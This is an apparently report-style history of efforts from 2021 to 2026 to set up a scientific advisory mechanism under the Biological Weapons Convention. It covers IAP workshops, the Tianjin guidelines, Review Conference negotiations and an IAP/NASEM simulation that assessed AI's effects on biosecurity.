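While UNIDIR was preparing its study, the Federation of American Scientists, a US science-policy organisation, began a series of workshops on the same problem. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) was a key partner, and several members of its Biosecurity Working Group were invited. According to IAP's *An Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (2021), the first session, on 18 March, brought together 40 senior scientists, diplomats, academics and others. They aimed to prepare a recommendation for the Ninth Review Conference.

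On 25 March, speakers described advisory bodies in other international organisations and recent proposals for the BWC. Participants agreed that a new process should be independent, strictly technical and free from political considerations, but disagreed about its size, composition and members' qualifications. The organisers planned a second workshop for later that year to settle these points and finish a proposal.

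The disagreement was therefore about how to achieve shared aims, though aims and methods are hard to separate, since whether a body is independent depends largely on who picks its members. Still, IAP had gone from endorsing a call for reform written by others, at the 2017 Meeting of States Parties, to helping work out what the reform should be.

### The Tianjin guidelines and the side event of April 2022

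IAP's next recorded side event was about codes of conduct for scientists. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists grew out of a model code that China and Pakistan proposed to States Parties in 2018. Representatives of IAP, Tianjin University's Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed the guidelines and revised the drafts after online workshops with scientists and biosecurity experts from several countries. The guidelines set out ten principles for responsible research, which institutions and governments can use when they write their own codes. IAP endorsed the guidelines in July 2021.

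On 6 April 2022, during the Preparatory Committee for the Ninth Review Conference, IAP's secretariat and China's mission in Geneva held an online side event called "Biosecurity for All: The Role of Scientists". The InterAcademy Partnership's *Biosecurity for All* (2022) names Iqbal Parker of the University of Cape Town, who had spoken at IAP's 2017 event, as moderator. The four panellists were:

- Luis Alberto Ochoa Carrera of the Mexican Biosafety Association
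- Flerida Cariño, a former biochemistry professor at the University of the Philippines
- Tatyana Novossiolova of the Center for the Study of Democracy
- Zhao Chihong of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention

Each was to talk about their own work on biosecurity and their experience with the guidelines.

The event continued the work IAP had begun with its 2005 statement. The guidelines had unusually broad support for that year. The Preparatory Committee met soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Russian allegations about US-funded laboratories there were already causing bitter arguments. Chinese and American institutions had developed the guidelines together, so delegations might plausibly agree on them.

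### Papers and side events at the Ninth Review Conference

The conference opened on 28 November 2022. The programme of side events on the conference page of UNODA (2022) lists none organised by IAP. Russia held a side event on 30 November to promote its proposals for a scientific advisory committee and an open-ended working group. Tianjin University's centre and the Chinese foreign ministry held two on the Tianjin guidelines, on 29 November and 7 December.

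IAP also does not appear to have made a separate statement. BWPP names 12 organisations that spoke individually in the session for non-governmental bodies, including IAP's two partners on the guidelines, but not IAP. IAP may have supported the joint statement from several organisations that opened the session, as it had supported one in 2017.

Five of the working papers that UNODA lists were about how to organise scientific advice, and they approached it differently:

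| Paper | Submitted by | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| WP.10 | Switzerland | Establish a science and technology "advisory process" |
| WP.14 | Russia | Establish a Scientific Advisory Committee |
| WP.20 | Canada and Germany | Explore possible review mechanisms |
| WP.53 | Azerbaijan, for the Non-Aligned Movement | Proposals for the Final Document on science, the work programme and the Implementation Support Unit |
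| WP.65 | North Macedonia | Draft terms of reference and rules of procedure for an advisory process |

Russia's paper had the same title as its 2016 proposal, and Canada and Germany's had the same title as the UNIDIR study. North Macedonia's was the most practical because it dealt with rules, which a body needs before it can start work. Ljupčo Gjorgjinski, the diplomat whom the conference president had asked to find common ground on science, was also from North Macedonia.

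At the start of the conference, Russia left the Eastern European Group and announced a regional group of its own. It said that one member of the Eastern European Group, which it did not name, had blocked its nominations for conference posts. Russia's 2016 plan had relied on the three regional groups to appoint the committee. Any similar plan would now also have to settle whether a group of one country was entitled to an equal share of the seats.

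### How the proposal shrank

BWPP reported that nobody in the opening debate denied that science was changing quickly, and almost everyone who raised the subject wanted some form of ongoing, systematic review. Iran, however, stressed that any review should have "tangible results for developing states".

On 6 December delegations discussed a first outline of decisions for the coming years. A science review was the part that most of them supported most vocally, but at least one delegation strongly criticised it. The proposal then went through four versions in the final week:

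| Discussed on | Name | What the text contained |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December | Scientific Advisory Process | A hybrid model, with a science officer among four new staff posts |
| 14 December | Scientific Advisory Board | Still essentially a hybrid, but with many details removed; a science officer among two new posts |
| 15 December | Scientific Advisory Group | A hybrid with a smaller Scientific Reporting Committee; the same two posts |
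| 16 December | None | A commitment to develop a mechanism; one new post with no stated subject |

Some of the cuts made agreement harder. Once the details were gone, delegates asked how the parts of the science body would work together. Others complained of an imbalance between the science proposal and the proposal for a separate steering group on peaceful cooperation. Supporters replied that the two had different, complementary roles.

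Late on 14 December, Iran rejected most of the plan for future work. The delegation cited sanctions when asked afterwards for its reason. In 2016 Iran had struck out the substantive parts of the Eighth Review Conference's final document, arguing that a busy programme of meetings would make governments too comfortable without a legally binding agreement. Neither explanation had much to do with how a scientific board should work, so choosing between 20 members and 180 could not have resolved either objection.

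The next evening, delegates negotiated the science and cooperation sections together. They shortened the science section that night but left the cooperation section mostly intact. Talks moved to a smaller room at 11.10 p.m. and continued the following day. In the final text, which delegates adopted on 16 December, neither section described how its body would work.

### What the conference decided

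The United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) covers the decision on science in one paragraph. States Parties decided "to develop with a view to establishing a mechanism" that would "review and assess scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention" and give them "relevant advice". This committed them to work towards a mechanism but did not create one. The new Working Group of States Parties was to "make appropriate recommendations" for establishing it.

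The paragraph on science does not specify the body's name, size, membership, budget or method of choosing topics, and it drops the hybrid model. It also lacks the phrase "open to all States Parties", which appears in a matching paragraph that provides for a mechanism on cooperation. Governments could therefore still argue for a small expert board, an open forum or a combination of the two.

The conference did not endorse the Tianjin guidelines either. China and Pakistan had submitted a paper on them, with Brazil and North Macedonia as co-sponsors, and BWPP lists endorsement of the guidelines among the proposals that had broad support but were dropped in the search for consensus. The conference also failed to agree on its usual article-by-article review of the treaty, so it produced no new joint statement on how the ban applies to recent science.

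The States Parties' Working Group was to meet for 15 days a year from 2023 to 2026 and was encouraged to finish before the end of 2025. It had to cover seven subjects, including science, verification and peaceful cooperation. Like the Review Conference, it would decide by consensus, and Guthrie wondered whether the disagreements that had stopped the conference would reappear in the group.

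## Testing an advisory body and presenting the result in Geneva, 2023 to 2026

The 2022 decision gave the States Parties' Working Group the task of recommending a science mechanism but did not specify how one would work from day to day. IAP and NASEM decided to simulate one and chose the hybrid model, with its open body and smaller expert group, because they thought governments were already leaning towards it. They had planned a single meeting but realised that a hybrid needed one for each stage.

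### How the simulation worked

The open-ended stage took place online on 14 November 2023. IAP and NASEM ran the same agenda twice that day so that people in different time zones could join. More than 75 experts from 40 countries took part, according to IAP's *Towards a Scientific Advisory Body for the Biological Weapons Convention*. The main speakers were Kavita Berger of NASEM, Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham and Tshilidzi Marwala, an artificial intelligence (AI) engineer who heads the United Nations University.

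The topic was how AI might affect biosecurity. The organisers chose it themselves because interest in machine learning had surged that year. They kept it broad so that participants in the online meeting could narrow it for the second stage.

That stage was a meeting in Trieste, Italy, on 27–28 February 2024, with 38 participants from 32 countries and 20 online observers. Some participants took the roles that a real advisory body would need. Peter McGrath of IAP was chair, with vice-chairs from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, Switzerland and the United States, and rapporteurs from Iran and Argentina. Jonathan Forman of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States was science adviser.

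The InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body Procedural Report* (2024) explains how the organisers found participants. They approached national academies, followed up names that States Parties suggested and asked other scientific institutions for advice. They put scientific credentials ahead of nationality, then looked for a balance of regions, genders and career stages. They used the UN's five regional groups instead of the Convention's three, so they did not have to decide how to treat the new group whose only member is Russia. Participants had personal name tags as a reminder that they were speaking for themselves, not for their countries.

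After three briefings and a general discussion, the participants split into two groups. Both groups discussed how AI could help or harm biotechnology and international cooperation, and how it could help or harm security. Forman drafted a report overnight, and the participants corrected it and accepted a preliminary version as an accurate record. IAP thought an established board would need about a month for the same work.

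Where participants disagreed, the report gave both views. For example, some expected AI to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by making information easier to share, while others expected AI to widen it. According to a note in the report, the first discussion had considered only access to the tools, not the money and skills needed to run them. Participants in the 2019 exercise had similar misunderstandings.

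### The advice on artificial intelligence

Participants thought AI could greatly affect the Convention, but they were wary of hype about its risks and benefits. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024), they stressed that AI tools produce digital information, and that making anything physical from it still takes laboratories, equipment and skilled people. They noted that there were no reports of attempts to develop a weapon with AI. Some were concerned that AI would make dangerous agents easier to obtain. Others pointed out that traditional threats might still be easier to carry out, and that worrying about AI could distract governments from preparing for them.

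They considered AI-assisted protein design the most immediately relevant capability, because it is useful for making drugs but could be misused. But they also expected AI to help with disease surveillance, vaccine development and investigations of suspected attacks. It could also summarise the reports that States Parties exchange to build confidence in each other's compliance.

The report made no formal recommendations, but participants suggested a continuing review of AI, a primer for diplomats, and a temporary working group of specialists to look at protein design and similar developments.

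Some of the participants' assessment was soon out of date. In 2024 they listed, as one limitation, that protein design tools did not scale up to systems as complex as viruses. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who chairs the States Parties' Working Group, opened a session in August 2026 by citing recent reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature. The participants had expected some of the limitations to ease, but the speed of this change is a good argument for the continuing review they asked for, which no single meeting can provide.

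### What a simulation without governments can show

The InterAcademy Partnership called the exercise "compelling evidence" that a hybrid mechanism is "both feasible and beneficial". The evidence for feasibility is fairly good, because experts from 32 countries, including Iran and the United States, discussed a new and contentious subject and accepted a common text within two days.

The evidence that two stages are better than one is much weaker. The online meeting was supposed to narrow the subject, but the Trieste meeting covered almost the same subject matter, and its discussion groups raised many of the same issues. The participants then proposed handing the more specific technical questions to a temporary working group, which would be a third stage. The organisers also had nothing to compare the hybrid with, because they did not give the same subject to a small group working alone.

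A bigger limitation is that governments had no control over the exercise. IAP and NASEM chose the topic, decided whom to invite to both stages, supplied the chair and assessed the result. In a treaty body, governments would argue over the topic and the members, and one objection could block either. The participants also had little at stake, because no government had to act on their report and the lack of recommendations left less to dispute. If a real committee proposed tighter oversight of a technology that some country was selling, its members might come under pressure from home. The Trieste meeting could not show how they would respond.

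Both meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not identify the speaker. This probably made the discussion franker, but it also means readers of the reports cannot tell whether opinions divided along national lines, which is what a sceptical government would most want to know.

The simulation was more useful for finding practical problems that would arise no matter who chose the members. Some participants needed help with visas. The subject required people from outside the life sciences, including social scientists. Observers made the meeting more transparent but raised the question of what should stay confidential. IAP advised governments to settle these matters early, along with how to select members and topics and how to make sure States Parties used the advice. In a harder test, governments would nominate the participants, who would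 have to make recommendations on a subject governments already disagree about.

### Presenting the results

IAP first presented the results at a webinar on 25 April 2024, which it organised with UNIDIR and the Friends of the Chair, the diplomats who lead the Working Group's discussions on particular subjects. *IAP Releases Meeting Report* names Bárbara Bélkior de Souza e Silva, a Brazilian diplomat, as the opening speaker. Ourania Kosti, IAP's executive director, presented the findings and James Revill of UNIDIR moderated. Peter Babigumira Ahabwe, a technical adviser at Uganda's health ministry who had been a vice-chair in Trieste, closed the webinar.

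The side event followed on 11 December 2024, during the Working Group's fifth session, in the week delegates were due to discuss the science mechanism. It was one of 20 side events UNODA listed for the session. It ran for 90 minutes over lunch at the Palais des Nations, at the same time as a Nuclear Threat Initiative event where Revill was speaking.

McGrath introduced and moderated three speakers, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC*:

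- Ljupčo Gjorgjinski, one of the Friends of the Chair, argued that the Convention badly needed an advisory body.
- María Garzón Maceda of UNIDIR went over the history of the idea, including UNIDIR's survey of States Parties and the hybrid option that IAP had tested.
- Ahabwe described how Uganda had set up a scientific advisory mechanism to help it manage COVID-19, and what a similar body could do for the Convention.

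The InterAcademy Partnership had also announced a fourth speaker, Leandro Antures Mariosi, but did not mention him in its account afterwards.

Twenty-six people attended in person, from Australia, China, Czechia, the European Union, India, Pakistan, Poland, Portugal, Singapore, Timor-Leste and Türkiye, among others. More than 50 people watched on IAP's YouTube channel. The in-person audience was less than half the size of those IAP had reported in 2018 and August 2019, and the online figure does not distinguish delegates from other viewers.

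Representatives of Iran and Pakistan were among those who asked the panel what the body might do and what difficulties it would face. Their participation matters more than the size of the audience because Iran had rejected most of the plan for future work at the 2022 Review Conference, and a Pakistani diplomat, Husham Ahmed, was another of the Friends of the Chair. IAP did not publish the individual questions, so it is hard to say whether they reflected objections or interest.

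In closing, McGrath said that there had been progress but that the concept needed more refinement before, and even while, a body was set up. This was more cautious than IAP's procedural report and probably more persuasive to governments that still had doubts.

Six days earlier the International Science Council, a federation of scientific unions and academies, had held its own lunchtime event at the same session. It had taken a different approach, forming an expert group in August 2024 to help the Friends of the Chair. The group commented on the text under negotiation. The resulting paper, *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025), recommends that the experts be able to raise subjects on their own initiative. It also suggests informal briefings like the OPCW's "Science for Diplomats".

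IAP and the Council largely agreed, but they were not quite independent, since Forman was both the science adviser in Trieste and the lead author of the Council's paper.

### From a draft mechanism to a draft report

The States Parties' Working Group held three sessions in 2023 and two in 2024. At the December 2024 session, delegates discussed a text by the Friends of the Chair on how to set up the science mechanism. They did not agree on it, although Forman and colleagues considered the draft decision "very mature".

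The chair included a full design in his draft report of October 2025, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The mechanism would have three parts:

| Body | Members | Meetings | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from any State Party that nominates one | Four days a year | Broad review of the assigned topics |
| Reporting Committee | 25 experts appointed by the Review Conference | Two meetings a year, three days each | Findings and recommendations |
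| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 people, including outside experts | As needed | Advice on one narrow question |

IAP simulated this hybrid design, which predates the simulation. The Reporting Committee would have a harder job than the Trieste group because it would have to make recommendations. All three bodies would work by consensus but record minority views. Members would serve as individuals and disclose conflicts of interest, but governments would nominate the members of the two standing bodies.

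The draft addressed some objections governments had raised in UNIDIR's 2021 survey. Review Conferences would set broad themes, and the annual Meeting of States Parties could choose specific topics within them. States Parties' compulsory contributions would pay for committee members to take part. Staffing was less clear, because the section on science reserved three new posts in the Implementation Support Unit for the mechanism, while another section created only three new posts in total, to be shared between the mechanism, peaceful cooperation and other tasks.

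### The remaining disputes

The seventh session ended in December 2025 without adopting a final report, as Richard Guthrie recorded in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). Meyer called an eighth session for February 2026. By then, most of the arguments about science concerned how much control governments should keep. Guthrie describes them in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

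One dispute was over whether the experts had to agree on every report. Some delegations wanted them to, while others, including the chair, recognised that a scientific judgement is not the same as a political one. The two sides were closer than they seemed, because many who wanted consensus would accept a report that set out the differing views.

Delegations also disagreed about whether the mechanism should continue until a Review Conference closed it or lapse unless each Review Conference renewed it. Review Conferences decide by consensus, so a single government could prevent the mechanism's closure under the first option or end it by blocking renewal under the second.

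Delegations had a similar argument over the annual meetings. Some wanted the meetings to oversee the mechanism and take decisions, while others wanted to limit their role. If only a Review Conference could set up a temporary working group, the experts might wait years to study something urgent. The text's alternative would let a group go ahead unless a State Party objected, which would be quicker but would give each one a veto.

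At the ninth session, on 17–21 August 2026, Meyer kept consensus and annual meetings out of the plenary so that delegates could make progress on other issues. UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit held two events alongside the session, one of which discussed consensus. UNIDIR (2026) reports that speakers with experience of other advisory bodies thought it legitimate, and often more useful, to record dissent openly in a final report. They also said that scientific advice has an effect only once someone translates it for diplomats.

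UNIDIR's event drew on bodies that already advise governments, such as the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, whereas IAP had to invent one. UNIDIR's event is therefore better evidence of how experts handle political pressure, though the bodies it drew on work under different rules from the BWC's. The second event presented practical tools, including a scale from the research organisation RAND for grading the risks of AI-enabled biological tools. IAP tested frameworks with a similar purpose in 2019.

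In the formal session, delegates agreed that the science mechanism's Review Group would report every year and that each Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation. They also agreed on text about the Review Group's topics, the composition of the Reporting Committee and the time limits on temporary working groups. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out the science mechanism as an area of progress.

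On 18 August, every delegation except the United States joined a consensus on wording about geography and gender in the choice of experts. Delegates also asked what should happen to an expert who hid a conflict of interest and whether the nominating government would be to blame, but they did not reach an answer. Guthrie, who has made conflict-of-interest declarations himself, wrote in his CBW Events report that experts take them seriously because a false one can damage a career.

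By the end of the session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, by the Implementation Support Unit's count. This figure overstates how close the group was to success, because it measures the amount of text and not its difficulty. The agreement was also provisional, so no paragraph would bind a government if the whole report failed.

The science mechanism also depended on the rest of the package. Some delegations wanted it and the mechanism for peaceful cooperation to be equally prominent, and governments still disagreed about export controls on biological materials and technology. Most delegations broadly supported the direction of the talks, but Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who had presided over the 2022 Review Conference, was optimistic about a deal in December but warned that without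 one "the whole process risks imploding".

### December 2026

UNODA scheduled the tenth session, the last under the group's mandate, for 7–11 December 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told delegates in a video message on the first day that the Convention still had no permanent body to assess scientific developments, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The annual Meeting of States Parties was due to follow on 14–16 December.

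Even if the report were adopted, the Tenth Review Conference in 2027 would still have to decide whether to create the mechanism. Meyer wanted parts of the package ready for that conference to put into effect immediately, so that they would not have to wait for the next one in 2032. Some individual delegates had begun to wonder whether another forum would be more productive if the talks failed. Guthrie suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and could accommodate scientific advice on investigating alleged attacks. Because the Protocol has no article on peaceful cooperation, governments would not have to negotiate two matching mechanisms.
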